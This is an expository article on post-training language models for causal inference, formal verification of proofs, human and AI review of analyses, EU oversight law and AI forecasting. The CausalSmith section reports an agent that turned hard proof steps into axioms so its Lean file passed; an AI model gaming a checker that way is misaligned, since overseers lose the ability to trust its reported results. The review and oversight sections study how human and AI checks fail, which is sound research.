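A program can generate any number of causal problems with answers. This makes such problems convenient for post-training, the training a model gets after it has learned to predict text.

In *Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?*, Chen, Chen and Lu (2026) generated random causal graphs with ten variables, attached an equation to each variable and turned the results into questions with numerical answers. The questions cover seven quantities, including average effects, indirect effects and the probability that a cause was necessary for an outcome. Some graphs use realistic names and relations, some use real names with random relations, and some use four-letter strings. Chen and colleagues then trained a 14-billion-parameter model and tested it on CaLM, an existing benchmark.

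| Model | Score on CaLM |
|---|---|
| 14B model before training | 27.2% |
| After a short first round of worked solutions | 51.0% |
| After more worked solutions | 70.2% |
| After reinforcement learning instead | 93.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (671B), no extra training | 57.0% |
| OpenAI o3, no extra training | 55.4% |

During reinforcement learning, the model wrote its own solutions to 3,500 questions and received a reward for a correct final answer in the right format. This was much more effective than training it to imitate worked solutions.

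The comparison with o3 is less impressive than it looks, because the trained model had practised the test's format and conventions. Answers must match the key exactly, to four decimal places. Qwen3-235B, a large general model, scored zero on four of the seven question types, which suggests that it struggled with the format as much as with causal reasoning.

The answer key may also be part of the problem. In an example from the training data, appearance is "high" in 43.58% of cases with low traffic congestion and 5.11% of cases with high congestion. The question asks whether, in the low-congestion cases, high congestion would have made a high appearance more likely. High congestion would have made it much less likely, but the key gives "Yes" and 0.3847 because it subtracts the hypothetical probability from the actual one. One example doesn't show how common this error is, or whether CaLM has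 it too. But the training data were built by copying CaLM's method, and o3 did worst on questions of this type, getting 30% right, while the trained model got 90% right.

### Has the trained model learned a shortcut?

The fine-tuning experiment on CLadder showed that high scores on a generator's own questions prove little. Chen and colleagues therefore edited CaLM's questions to make five harder tests. They reworded the questions, removed the instruction that names the quantity to calculate, kept only problems that require adjusting for a confounder, added two irrelevant facts, or removed two necessary ones.

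The model trained with reinforcement learning scored 86.5% on the confounding problems and 92.0% when the questions contained useless facts. DeepSeek-R1 scored 40.7% on the confounding problems. Removing the instruction lowered the scores of the two models trained with reinforcement learning by about 3 points on average, and DeepSeek-R1's score by almost 20.

The test with missing facts is the most relevant to abstention. When instructed to answer "LACK_CONDITION" if a question could not be solved, the model did so correctly 86.5% of the time. However, every question in this set appears to be missing a fact, so a model that always gave this answer would score 100%. The result means little unless we also know how often the model gives this answer to solvable questions under the same prompt.

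The trained model has probably learned more than surface cues. Comparing two percentages, as the simple rule for CLadder does, would not give an answer correct to four decimal places, and the model can ignore numbers it doesn't need. But all five tests are edited versions of the kind of question it trained on. A model could pass most of them by recognising the type of question, picking out the right probabilities and applying a formula. That would help an analyst with calculation, but not with deciding which arrows belong in the hospital's graph.

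### Practice with simulated worlds

Other training targets counterfactual questions, which models answer poorly even when they have all the rules. In *CauSim*, Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar (2026) had language models write small causal systems as Python programs, adding one variable at a time, with automatic checks after each addition. Running a program then gives the answer to any what-if question about the system.

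Researchers trained the small model Qwen2.5-3B on systems with meaningless names, starting with two variables and moving up to four, six and then eight. At each stage, the model attempted the questions and then trained on its own correct solutions. The tests used new systems with up to ten variables, and some of these systems were medical, a subject absent from the training. The model had to predict every variable, not just the one of interest, so it could rarely succeed by guessing.

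| Model | Meaningless names | Medical systems |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B before training | 14.7% | 18.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B after training | 39.2% | 31.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, no causal training | 22.5% | 28.9% |
| Qwen3-4B, no causal training | 25.8% | 39.6% |
| GPT-5.5, no causal training | 44.7% | 60.9% |

The model gained about 24 points on systems like those in its training and 13 on medical ones. Qwen3-4B, which is newer and slightly larger, did better than the trained model on the medical systems without this training.

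Some of the improvement looks like a general skill. Training on programs with meaningless names also improved answers about medical systems described in ordinary English. It helped more than training on English descriptions of the systems with meaningless names, which is hard to explain if the model had only learned what the training text looks like. Scores also rose on problems that other researchers built. Astorga and colleagues caution that such results do not guarantee that a model has learned the underlying mechanisms.

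A 7B model improved about as much from training on systems it had written itself as from training on systems written by GPT-5, so the supply of practice problems should not be a limit. But CauSim does not reward a model for abstaining when the facts leave the answer open. If the observed facts are consistent with several outcomes, it rewards the model for choosing any one of them.

### From a story to a formula

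An agent doesn't have to learn the rules of identification if it can run a program that applies them. Chen and colleagues used one such program, DoWhy, to find the adjustment variables for their training questions. For the hospital, the division of labour would look like this:

1. The model reads the story and lists the variables: treatment T, recovery R and severity S. It marks any that nobody recorded.
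2. It turns each causal statement into an arrow. "Doctors treat the sickest patients first" becomes S → T.
3. It states the quantity it wants, P(R | do(T)).
4. The identification algorithm searches for an equivalent formula that contains no "do", since only such a formula can be computed from the records.
5. If the algorithm finds one, the agent estimates it from the data. If none exists, the agent abstains or looks for more information.

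The fourth step uses Pearl's do-calculus, three rules for rewriting such expressions. Each rule applies only if the graph meets a certain condition. The derivation for the hospital starts from an identity that holds in any graph:

P(R | do(T)) = Σₛ P(R | do(T), S = s) × P(S = s | do(T))

Treatment doesn't affect severity in this graph, so one rule allows the algorithm to delete the "do" from the last factor:

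= Σₛ P(R | do(T), S = s) × P(S = s)

Once severity is held fixed, no backdoor path between treatment and recovery remains open. Another rule then allows it to replace do(T) with T:

= Σₛ P(R | T, S = s) × P(S = s)

This is the backdoor adjustment formula. If the story changes, so does the output:

| Story | Arrows, besides T → R | Output | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff recorded severity before treatment | S → T, S → R | Σₛ P(R \| T, S = s) × P(S = s) | +10 points |
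| Staff recorded it later, and treatment had affected it | T → S, S → R | P(R \| T) | −14 points |
| Nobody recorded severity | S → T, S → R, with S hidden | No formula exists | Unknown |

The algorithm is exact in all three cases. But if the model misreads the second story and draws the first graph, the program reasons correctly from the wrong graph, and a harmful treatment seems to help.

Giving the formal work to a tool should still prevent most of the errors that agents made with instruments and front-door graphs on CausalDS, since the agents were good at recovering a causal graph from a story. It would not have helped GPT-5.3 with the study of home visits to infants, because a graph drawn for a randomised trial has no confounders to adjust for.

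### Checking a formula the model has written

The same rules can check a model's work afterwards. *Uncovering Hidden Correctness in LLM Causal Reasoning via Symbolic Verification* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces DoVerifier, a program that takes a causal graph and two expressions and searches for a chain of valid steps from one to the other. For example, P(R | do(T), S) and P(R | T, S) look different but are always equal in the first hospital graph.

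DoVerifier was tested on four small, older models, which had to answer CLadder questions with formulas. Mistral-7B scored 58% when its formulas had to match the reference exactly, and 94% when DoVerifier checked them. The other three models gained much less, between 2 and 16 points. A benchmark that only compares strings can therefore badly underrate a model that writes correct answers in an unusual form.

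Using a language model as the judge was not a good substitute. For one Llama model, 88% of the answers matched the reference exactly, but GPT-4o accepted only 66%, so it must have rejected at least 22% of the model's answers despite an exact match. He and colleagues suspect that seeing the causal graph confused the judge.

He and colleagues also used the rules to give feedback. The program compared each formula with the graph that the model had drawn, reported problems such as conditioning on a mediator, and let the model try once more. Accuracy rose for all four models. The largest gain was from 73% to 93%, and the smallest was from 84% to 87%. He and colleagues acknowledge that some of the improvement may come from having a second attempt.

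The feedback doesn't require an answer key, so a hospital could use it on its own analyses. But it relies on the model's graph and doesn't take the original question into account. A formula can therefore pass even if the graph is wrong or the formula correctly answers a different question.

### Evolving better estimates

Agents' intervals tend to be too narrow, even with the right formula. *InferenceEvolve* (Wang, Zhao and Chen, 2026) tries to improve estimation by trial and error. A language model writes a program that estimates an effect and its uncertainty, the system scores the program on simulated data with known effects, and language models rewrite the best programs. After 100 rounds, the system tests the best program on datasets not used in those rounds.

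One of the tests was a 2022 competition on the effects of a health policy, for which 58 human submissions exist. The first program GPT-5 wrote had a typical error of 33.1, and its 90% intervals contained the true effect only 40% of the time. These are the results after evolution:

| | Typical error | 90% intervals containing the true effect |
|---|---|---|
| Human submissions, median | 23.2 | 57% |
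| Evolved programs, median of 12 | 18.8 | 84% |

The best evolved program had an error of 14.4, lower than 51 of the human submissions. That figure overstates how well the method works, because Wang and colleagues picked the best of 12 after seeing the final scores. The median is a fairer measure and still shows a large improvement in the intervals.

Real data has no known effect to score against, so Wang and colleagues also scored programs by how closely they agreed with a standard estimate calculated from the observed data. This worked well on a benchmark about premature infants. On another, from a 2016 competition, none of the programs evolved this way beat the best ready-made method. Someone with a new dataset would not know in advance which benchmark it resembled. The standard estimate also adjusts only for recorded variables, so if a hidden confounder biases it, evolution will favour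 programs that reproduce the bias.

### What a checked proof guarantees

Statistical methods depend on theorems, and language models now write those too. Errors in a proof can be hard to spot, but a proof checker can rule them out. The best-known checker, Lean, is a programming language for writing mathematics in enough detail that a computer can verify every step.

If Lean accepts a proof, the theorem follows from its stated assumptions and from any axioms the proof uses. Lean could confirm, for instance, that adjusting for severity gives the correct effect if severity is the only confounder and every severity level includes both treated and untreated patients. Lean can't establish whether severity is the only confounder in a particular hospital, because that is an empirical question.

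A file can also pass Lean's check without proving what its author meant to prove:

- The author can leave a placeholder where a proof should be, or declare a difficult step to be an axiom. Lean will list both on request.
- The theorem can be empty. If someone defines "valid" so loosely that every estimator qualifies, a proof that a new estimator is valid means nothing.
- The formal statement can differ from the claim in the paper, for example by assuming more or concluding less.

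Only a comparison with the intended claim reveals the last two problems.

### Auditing the theorem as well as the proof

*CausalSmith* (Tan and Syrgkanis, 2026) describes a system that adds such a comparison. The system looks for an open question in the theory of causal inference, proposes a result in ordinary language, translates it into Lean and proves it. It can use a library of 8,179 checked definitions and theorems, including proofs that the backdoor and front-door formulas are correct.

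The audit breaks each paper into statements, often about a hundred. Several agents compare each statement's Lean and English versions and flag any Lean version that is stronger or weaker than intended. Two different models then recheck everything. Tan and Syrgkanis had seen the need for these checks in earlier runs. In one, an agent turned the hard steps into axioms, and in another, a changed assumption meant that the Lean code proved less than the paper claimed.

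The system accepted 14 of 144 recorded runs, judged 59 sound but not original enough, and rejected 71. All 14 accepted results fill a specific gap in existing work, for example by finding the best possible accuracy for a known problem. The system accepted none of the 100 runs that tried to relax an assumption, compare methods or pose a new kind of problem. Language models judged the ideas' originality and no independent experts checked the ratings, so it is unclear whether the ideas were poor.

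The audit has a similar weakness. Tan and Syrgkanis write that it "guarantees" a match between the formal statement and the claim, but they say they have not measured how often it errs. Comparing two versions of one statement should be easier than judging a whole paper, which AI reviewers do very badly according to evidence they cite. Still, language models both write the two versions and compare them, so the match is much less certain than the proof.

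### The assumptions that remain

The system's strongest result shows how much a checked theorem can leave open. It concerns a study of n patients who fall into d types, where an analyst adjusts for type. The best error that any method can guarantee, measured as a mean squared error and ignoring constant factors, is

1/n + (d / (n log n))²

The first term is ordinary sampling error, and the second is the error added by having many types. Earlier researchers had proved that no method can beat this limit, but the methods they analysed fell short of it. CausalSmith found a method that reaches it. Lean checked the proof for the new method but not the limit, which appears in the theorem as an assumption taken from the earlier paper.

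The theorem also assumes that every type includes reasonable shares of treated and untreated patients, and that the recorded types capture all confounding. A hospital could check the first condition in its records, but the second depends on how its doctors choose whom to treat, which the records may not show.

A model could at least ask the doctors. Neither Chen and colleagues' training nor CauSim rewards it for asking, because every training problem already includes the causal relations. Astorga and colleagues suggest future work on getting models to seek out missing causal information.

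## What does human review add, and when could it be dropped?

Human review helps most when the reviewer knows something that the AI system doesn't, or is better at the task. It helps much less when the reviewer only reads a finished answer, because people often accept wrong answers from AI. Where mistakes do little harm and can be reversed, the effort of checking every analysis may already outweigh the benefit. Dropping review where mistakes do serious harm would require agents with a far lower error rate than any test described so far has shown. Some decisions would stay with people even if agents made no mistakes, because they depend on authority rather than skill.

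### Four things people supply

| What people supply | In the hospital example | Could a better model take it over? |
|---|---|---|
| Facts that nobody has recorded | Whether staff rated severity before or after treatment began | Partly, by asking the right person |
| The question and the acceptable risk | Whether a ten-point gain in recovery is worth the side effects | It could advise, but it has no authority to decide |
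| Error-checking | Noticing that an analysis wrongly adjusted for fever | Yes |
| Responsibility | Answering to patients if the decision harms them | No, unless laws and institutions change |

Since the hospital's table fits two opposite explanations, even a perfect analyst needs somebody to say when staff rated severity. If a model flagged the missing information, a nurse could supply it in a minute. The nurse would be providing a fact rather than reviewing the analysis, and would not need to know any statistics. The hospital could also start recording the time of each rating, so that nobody would have to ask in future.

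Error-checking is the part of human review that is easiest to automate, but some kinds of error are proving harder to eliminate than others. *MBABench-2.0* (2026) tested agents on building financial spreadsheets. Among 12 Claude and GPT agents, 85% of the attempts with a wrong final figure failed because the agent had misread something or lacked professional judgment, and only 13% because of faults in building or delivering the spreadsheet. For eight agents from other developers, the shares were 52% and 47%. In one case, an agent let the share of customers using a product grow past 100%, which made the market look about 50 times too large. The stronger agents made far fewer technical errors but no fewer errors of reading and judgment. These results come from finance rather than causal inference, but GPT-5.3 made the same sort of error when it mistook an observational study of home visits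 for a randomised trial.

Spatial biologists, who study where cells and molecules lie within a tissue sample, now use AI agents to analyse their data. *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses* (2026) points out that a reviewer may have to consult the original images. For example, a fold in the sample could make one region look crowded with cells, leading the agent to a wrong conclusion even if its code were correct. The same paper describes an earlier study of 22 analysts who checked AI-generated analyses. Those comfortable with code read the code, while others relied on the plain-language explanations, or went back to the data when they couldn't tell where an intermediate result came from. Who reviews an analysis therefore affects which errors the review can find.

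### Judges and a risk score

*Evaluating AI and Machine Learning Algorithms for Causal Inference* (Imai, 2026) describes a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that tested what an algorithm adds to human judgment in real bail decisions. After an arrest, a judge decides whether to release the person on a signature bond, which requires no money up front, or to demand cash bail. Courts in more than 25 US states give judges a risk score calculated from the person's age and nine facts about their criminal history. The trial enrolled cases from 2017 to 2019. A computer calculated the score in every case, but the judge saw it only in a randomly chosen group.

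The score influenced the judges, whose decisions matched its recommendation in 76% of cases when they saw it and 70% when they didn't. But it did not make their decisions more accurate, and following the score alone would have been less accurate than letting the judges decide without it. The judges may have done better because they had more information, such as the police officer's affidavit and what the defence said about the person's job and family. The score was useful only when its recommendation was extreme.

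Nobody knows whether a person whom the judge did not release on a signature bond would have committed a crime if released, and more data of this kind could not settle this. Imai can therefore only put bounds on how the score would have done by itself. He also gave the score's inputs to Llama 3, an older language model, and it also did worse than the judges. That is little evidence about current models, and like the score, Llama 3 lacked the courtroom information.

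Which system is better also depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that for every 100 people arrested, the judges release 15 who go on to offend and require unnecessary bail from 10, while following the score would mean releasing 10 who offend and requiring unnecessary bail from 20. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the judges do better, with 25 mistakes against 30. If releasing someone who offends is four times as bad, the score does better, because counting each of those releases as four mistakes gives it a total of 60 against the judges' 70. In the real data, the judges were preferable when unnecessary bail was treated as a serious harm, and the comparison was otherwise ambiguous.

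A more capable model could estimate these error rates more precisely, but it is for the county's voters, legislators and courts to decide how many unnecessary bails to accept to prevent one crime. According to Imai, another reason people still make such decisions, even when they make them badly, is that the public may want to hold a person accountable rather than a machine.

### When people and AI work together

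Judges outperformed their algorithm, but in many tasks AI outperforms people. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports differences in standard deviations, using Hedges' g, where 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

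| People and AI together, compared with | Effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Whichever was better, people or AI | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better one, where that was people | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The better one, where that was AI | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

In the experiments Vaccaro and colleagues review, people usually did better with AI than alone, but when the AI was better than the people, the two together usually did worse than the AI alone. In one experiment, people spotted fake hotel reviews 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. When the same set-up was used for identifying birds in photographs, people alone scored 81%, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust their own judgment over the machine's. Neither explanations nor statements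 of the AI's confidence made a significant difference.

The evidence doesn't show that human review becomes harmful once agents overtake statisticians. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, which is only one way to divide the work. The results also varied enormously between experiments, and all of them predate the reasoning models discussed here. Most importantly, the analysis left out tasks that neither a person nor an AI can do alone. The hospital's question could easily be one of those, with the agent supplying the statistics and a nurse supplying the missing fact.

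Dividing the work between people and AI in advance may do better than letting people make the final decision, but only three of the experiments tested this. Their average effect was +0.22, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.87, so the benefit is unproven.

### Why people accept wrong answers

Automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output even when it is wrong, weakens human review because reviewers are there to catch errors. In the experiments in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people who saw the AI's suggestions adopted them 77% of the time when the AI was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. When they rejected a wrong suggestion, they gave the correct answer only 28.9% of the time. People who worked on smaller parts of a problem without seeing the AI's answer did not show this pattern.

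More explanation from an AI can make human reviewers less accurate. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) compared raters given various kinds of AI assistance with unassisted raters. When the AI was wrong, showing raters its evidence, reasoning and verdict together cut their odds of a correct rating by about 54%. If unassisted raters were right 70% of the time, that would lower their accuracy to about 52%. Showing the verdict alone, or evidence without a verdict, did not lower accuracy by a statistically significant amount. A wrong answer is presumably harder to reject when it comes with a persuasive argument, and modern agents write persuasive reports.

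AI reviewers can also be too trusting. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, had one model check figures in briefs that another had drafted from company filings. When the reviewer's estimate of the drafter's error rate was a tenth of the true rate, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief than when its estimate was correct. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs with the low estimate and in none with the correct one. The experiment involved a single reviewing model and no people, but the reviewer was equally able in both conditions, so it missed those errors because it checked less.

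The practical lesson for a hospital is to get the reviewer's own view first. A statistician could write down the causal graph, the necessary adjustments and the likely direction of the effect before opening the agent's report. This would take longer than just reading the report, and none of these experiments tested it on causal analyses.

### People reviewing statistical analyses

There is less direct evidence on people checking AI analyses. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), reviewers with PhD-level statistical training assessed 40 analyses written by agents, with three reviewers for each, without knowing that an AI had produced them. Their agreement was only 0.30, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. An AI reviewer matched the majority verdict on 28 of the 40. If three qualified people often disagree about whether an analysis has a major error,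 one person's approval is an unreliable safeguard.

The human reviewers and the AI reviewer both found no major errors in most of the analyses, even though the analyses reached opposite conclusions. Review therefore could not have resolved the disagreement, because there was usually no mistake to find. Gao and Xiao similarly point out that the differing choices of their 150 agents were largely ones that human researchers also make. Somebody still has to decide which version of the question matters, as part of choosing the question rather than checking for errors.

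Human reviewers notice problems that AI reviewers miss. *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) compared human reviewers with four AI agents on the same set of data-analysis projects. The humans raised 271 issues that none of the agents found, 77 of them about what the statistical results meant. They also asked whether the type of model suited the question and whether the conclusions followed from the evidence, which the agents did not do. The count leaves out issues that only the agents found, and there may be just as many of those.

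*LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science* (2026) reports that in the replication exercise by Brodeur and colleagues, AI-led teams were substantially worse than the others at finding coding and data errors. They had particular trouble with code that rested on a conceptual mistake. The subtitle of a newer paper, *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026), makes a stronger claim, that human oversight makes AI-assisted social science reliable. But the paper compared only 20 runs per condition and treats the patterns it found as exploratory. A system that succeeded in 14 of 20 runs could have a true success rate from about 46% to 88%.

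None of these studies measured how many planted errors human reviewers caught in causal analyses. That number matters most for deciding whether review is worthwhile.

### AI reviewers and shared errors

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to leading models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors, the worst caught 30, and the systems together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake.

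Omissions are also the errors that matter most in the hospital. A report that omits when staff rated severity contains no false statement for a reviewer to find. Seven errors are too few to show that AI reviewers generally miss omissions. Litvak also didn't measure false alarms, so a system could have scored well by flagging everything as an error.

*To Err Is Human* (2025) reports that an AI checker caught 60% of 90 errors planted in AI research papers. In a separate test on 60 published papers, the checker flagged 316 possible mistakes, and people confirmed 263 of them, or 83%. A 17% false alarm rate is tolerable if a person reviews each flag before acting on it, but less so if the checker can reject work by itself.

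Adding AI reviewers helps only if they miss different things. Suppose half of an agent's errors come from facts missing from the file. An AI reviewer that catches none of these but 80% of the rest would catch 40% of all errors. A second, independent reviewer with the same limits would raise this to 48%, and a hundred more could not raise it above 50%. A nurse who could supply the missing facts would add more than all these extra AI reviewers, even without knowing any statistics.

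People and AI can share blind spots too. The paper on spatial biologists cites evidence that people gave more weight to wrong AI estimates when the estimates matched their own initial errors. A reviewer who already believes the treatment is harmful will readily approve an agent's report that compares raw recovery rates.

People who have used both kinds of review tend to want both. AAAI, a large annual AI research conference, tried AI reviews alongside human ones for its 2026 meeting. In a survey reported in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026), 46.6% of the committee members who responded agreed that the AI had raised concerns a person would have struggled to find, and 49.4% agreed that it had overlooked points a person would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said that the AI review had changed their view of the paper. These responses are opinions, and nobody knew how many errors the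 papers contained. The responses fit the division of labour in Gao and Xiao's study, where agents checked the code before people read the reports.

### When is checking worth its cost?

A simple rule can show how the answer depends on the stakes. The numbers below are invented for illustration. Reviewing an analysis pays if

p × d × L > c + (1 − p) × f × r

The left side is the loss that review prevents on average. It multiplies the agent's error rate p, the share of errors that the reviewer catches d, and the loss from an error L. The right side is the cost of the review c, plus the cost of mistakenly rejecting good work, where f is the share of correct analyses that the reviewer rejects and r is the cost of each such rejection. Solving for p gives the error rate above which review pays:

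p* = (c + f × r) / (d × L + f × r)

Let a review cost $2,000, and let the reviewer reject 5% of correct analyses at a cost of $5,000 each.

| Loss from an error | Share of errors caught | Review pays if the error rate is above |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 50% | 4.5% |
| $100,000 | 10% | 22% |
| $10 million | 50% | 0.045% |
| $10 million | 10% | 0.22% |

On CausalDS's realistic exam, GPT-6 Astra failed 3.9% of tasks. If it had the same error rate on a company's own analyses, and each error cost $100,000, the company would save money by dropping this kind of review. If each error cost $10 million, the error rate would be nearly 90 times too high to drop it. But GPT-6 Astra may do much worse on real studies. The older GPT-5.3 chose the wrong design for 19% of questions from published research. An error rate that high would justify review in both of the cases where the reviewer catches half the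 errors.

Under the rule, the review in the second row would be dropped even though the agent is wrong one time in five, because a reviewer who approves nearly everything is hardly worth paying. It would be more sensible to find a better way of checking, since dropping the review leaves all of the errors in place.

The rule also treats d as fixed, but reviewers who rarely see an error may look less closely. In Lijo's model of checking, the reviewer chooses how long to spend. In his example, an error takes five minutes to find on average and ten hours to fix if missed, and checking stops being worthwhile once the error rate falls below about 0.85%. At higher error rates, a reviewer who knows the true rate spends less time checking as the language model improves, so the share of analyses with an undetected error stays at 0.85%. This exact result depends on Lijo's assumptions about how people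 search for mistakes, and he has not tested it on people.

An organisation also has to establish that the error rate is below the threshold. If an agent fails with probability q, the chance that k audits find no errors is (1 − q)ᵏ. Ruling out an error rate of 4.5% or more with 95% confidence therefore takes 66 clean audits. Ruling out a rate of 0.045% or more takes about 6,700, which at $2,000 each would cost over $13 million, more than the loss from a single error. If the auditors catch only half the errors, as in the example, they need roughly twice as many clean audits. The audited work must also resemble the future work, so a new model or a new kind of question would weaken the evidence.

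An organisation could therefore collect enough of its own evidence to justify dropping review for thousands of small, similar decisions, but not for rare decisions with very high stakes, however good the agent was. Even for the small decisions, it would make sense to keep auditing a random sample, because otherwise nobody would notice if the error rate rose. The next section discusses when error rates might fall far enough.

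A rule in dollars also leaves out much of what matters to a hospital. It treats harm to one patient as interchangeable with savings elsewhere, and someone has to choose L before doing the calculation.

### Can oversight rules make things worse?

Ben Green, who teaches public policy at the University of Michigan, argues that requiring human oversight can do harm. Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms and found that people are mostly unable to do what the policies ask of them. The policies therefore legitimise flawed algorithms by giving false reassurance, and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm. The person who signed off gets the blame, although they may have had little chance of spotting the problem. Green also told the Financial Times that overseers have many cases to review on a tight schedule, according to the Ford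 School's summary, *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025).

Instead, he proposes institutional oversight. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify it and show evidence that any planned human oversight works. The public would then review that justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

People are not always poor overseers. The judges in Dane County beat the risk score, and Vaccaro and colleagues found gains where people were better than the AI at the task. This answers the claim that oversight generally fails, but it also supports Green's remedy, because only a trial could have shown that the judges were worth keeping. The judges did not use the score well, though a county might have assumed they would.

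A more serious difficulty is that agents can behave in ways nobody tested before they were approved. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that nobody can list every sequence of actions an agent might take, and that neither advance testing nor reading its outputs will reliably catch its errors. It therefore calls for people to supervise agents as the agents work. For causal analyses, a reviewer could approve the agent's plan before it touches the data, since many of the errors on CausalDS were already visible at that stage. Green's demand for evidence would apply to such supervision too, and no trial has yet shown how many errors it would catch.

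His critique applies most strongly to requiring a reviewer's signature and least to giving people the power to stop a system. A hospital benefits from being able to reverse a harmful policy even if its reviewers miss most errors, as long as someone tracks what happens to patients.

### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act takes the approach that Green criticises, though with some awareness of the problem. The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires developers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight has to be in proportion to the risk, the system's autonomy and its context. As far as is appropriate, the people in charge must be able to:

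- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar

For most systems, Article 14 requires that people be able to intervene, not that they approve each output. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. That rule does not apply in policing, migration, border control and asylum cases if the law treats it as disproportionate.

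An overseer who is aware of automation bias may still give in to it, and Article 14 sets no standard for how many errors an overseer should catch. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that effective oversight remains hard to define and that compliance tests will be complex. A company could therefore formally comply with Article 14 by having a trained overseer and a working stop button, and still have no evidence that the overseer improves decisions.

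The duty does not apply yet, because an amending regulation published on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, postponed it in July 2026. It will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include many decisions about jobs, credit, education and policing. For AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices, it will apply from 2 August 2028. The Commission may limit the duty for these products where the other laws protect people equally well. An agent that only helps researchers analyse old records would probably fall outside both groups.

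High-risk systems in use before the relevant date are exempt from the requirement unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

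## How can one forecast when the gaps will close?

By late 2026, the best AI agents could do about half of the software tasks that take a skilled person a working week, and the length of task they can manage has been doubling roughly every four months. That trend covers software, not causal analysis. Even for software, it implies that agents will reach 99% reliability years after they reach 50%. A forecaster also has to choose which event to predict, because a high benchmark score, dependable work and an end to human review could come years apart.

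### Three questions with checkable answers

People who give dates for AI milestones often have different milestones in mind, as the blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, points out. A good forecasting question is one whose answer people will agree on afterwards, even if they disagree about AI. Here is one of each kind about causal work:

| Kind of forecast | Question, to resolve on 31 December 2028 |
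|---|---|
| Benchmark score | Has a language model fixed and correctly explained at least 90% of ACED's 54 comparison systems, averaged over three runs with 15 experiments each? |
| Reliability on real tasks | Has an agent made serious errors in at most 1% of 1,000 new analyses at five hospitals, according to at least two of three statisticians who know how staff collected the data? |
| People ceasing to review | Do at least 10 of the 50 largest US hospital systems state in writing that an agent's causal analysis can change treatment policy before a person approves it? |

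The first question would cost little to settle, and GPT-6 Astra's 43% is a starting point. Settling the second would cost $6 million at the $2,000 per review assumed earlier. The third depends on law, insurance and trust as well as ability. When Claude Mythos Preview set a record for autonomous work in May 2026, *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, published in Faster, Please!, argued that the record wouldn't by itself persuade companies to hand over control.

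### Fitting an S-curve to scores

A score cannot exceed 100%, so a straight line through past scores must eventually fail. Forecasters often fit an S-shaped logistic curve instead:

score = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

L is the ceiling, k sets the speed, and t₀ is the date when the score reaches half the ceiling. If L is 100%, the odds of success (successes divided by failures) grow by the same factor over periods of equal length.

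For example, OpenAI estimates in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its agents completed 23% of research tasks of two to four hours in March 2026 and 46% in October. The odds of completion rose from 0.30 to 0.85, a factor of 2.85 in seven months. If the odds kept growing at that rate, agents would complete 90% of these tasks around February 2028 and 99% in mid-2029.

But if one task in five is too ambiguous for anyone to complete, the ceiling is 80%. A curve with this ceiling fits the same two points and predicts 66% for May 2027, while the first curve predicts 71%. Those forecasts would be hard to tell apart in noisy data, yet the second curve never reaches 90%. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, makes the general point in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that small differences in early data can produce very different ceilings.

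The calculation also assumes that the tasks stayed equally hard. OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed what they gave the agents as the models improved, according to the Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The figures understate progress if staff handed over harder tasks, but overstate it if staff learned which tasks suit an agent. The average also combines very different success rates, such as 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

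### Contamination and saturation

Contamination can distort a trend in benchmark scores. Clarke and colleagues plotted models' accuracy on CLadder against their release dates and found a steady rise. But later models are more capable, and more copies of CLadder were on the web when their training data was collected. Release date therefore confounds the relationship between capability and exposure to the test, and the plot can't separate their effects on accuracy.

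Suppose a model reasons its way to the right answer on 70% of a test's questions. Its successor reasons no better but has learned patterns that answer 70% of the questions. If it reasons through the remaining 30% and gets 70% of those right, it scores 70% + 0.3 × 70% = 91%. Extending the trend from 70% to 91% would forecast how much of the test later models can answer from learned patterns, not how well they will reason.

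Many benchmarks saturate so quickly that there is no long series of scores to extrapolate, and scores on the harder benchmarks that replace them are not comparable with the old ones, as Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains.

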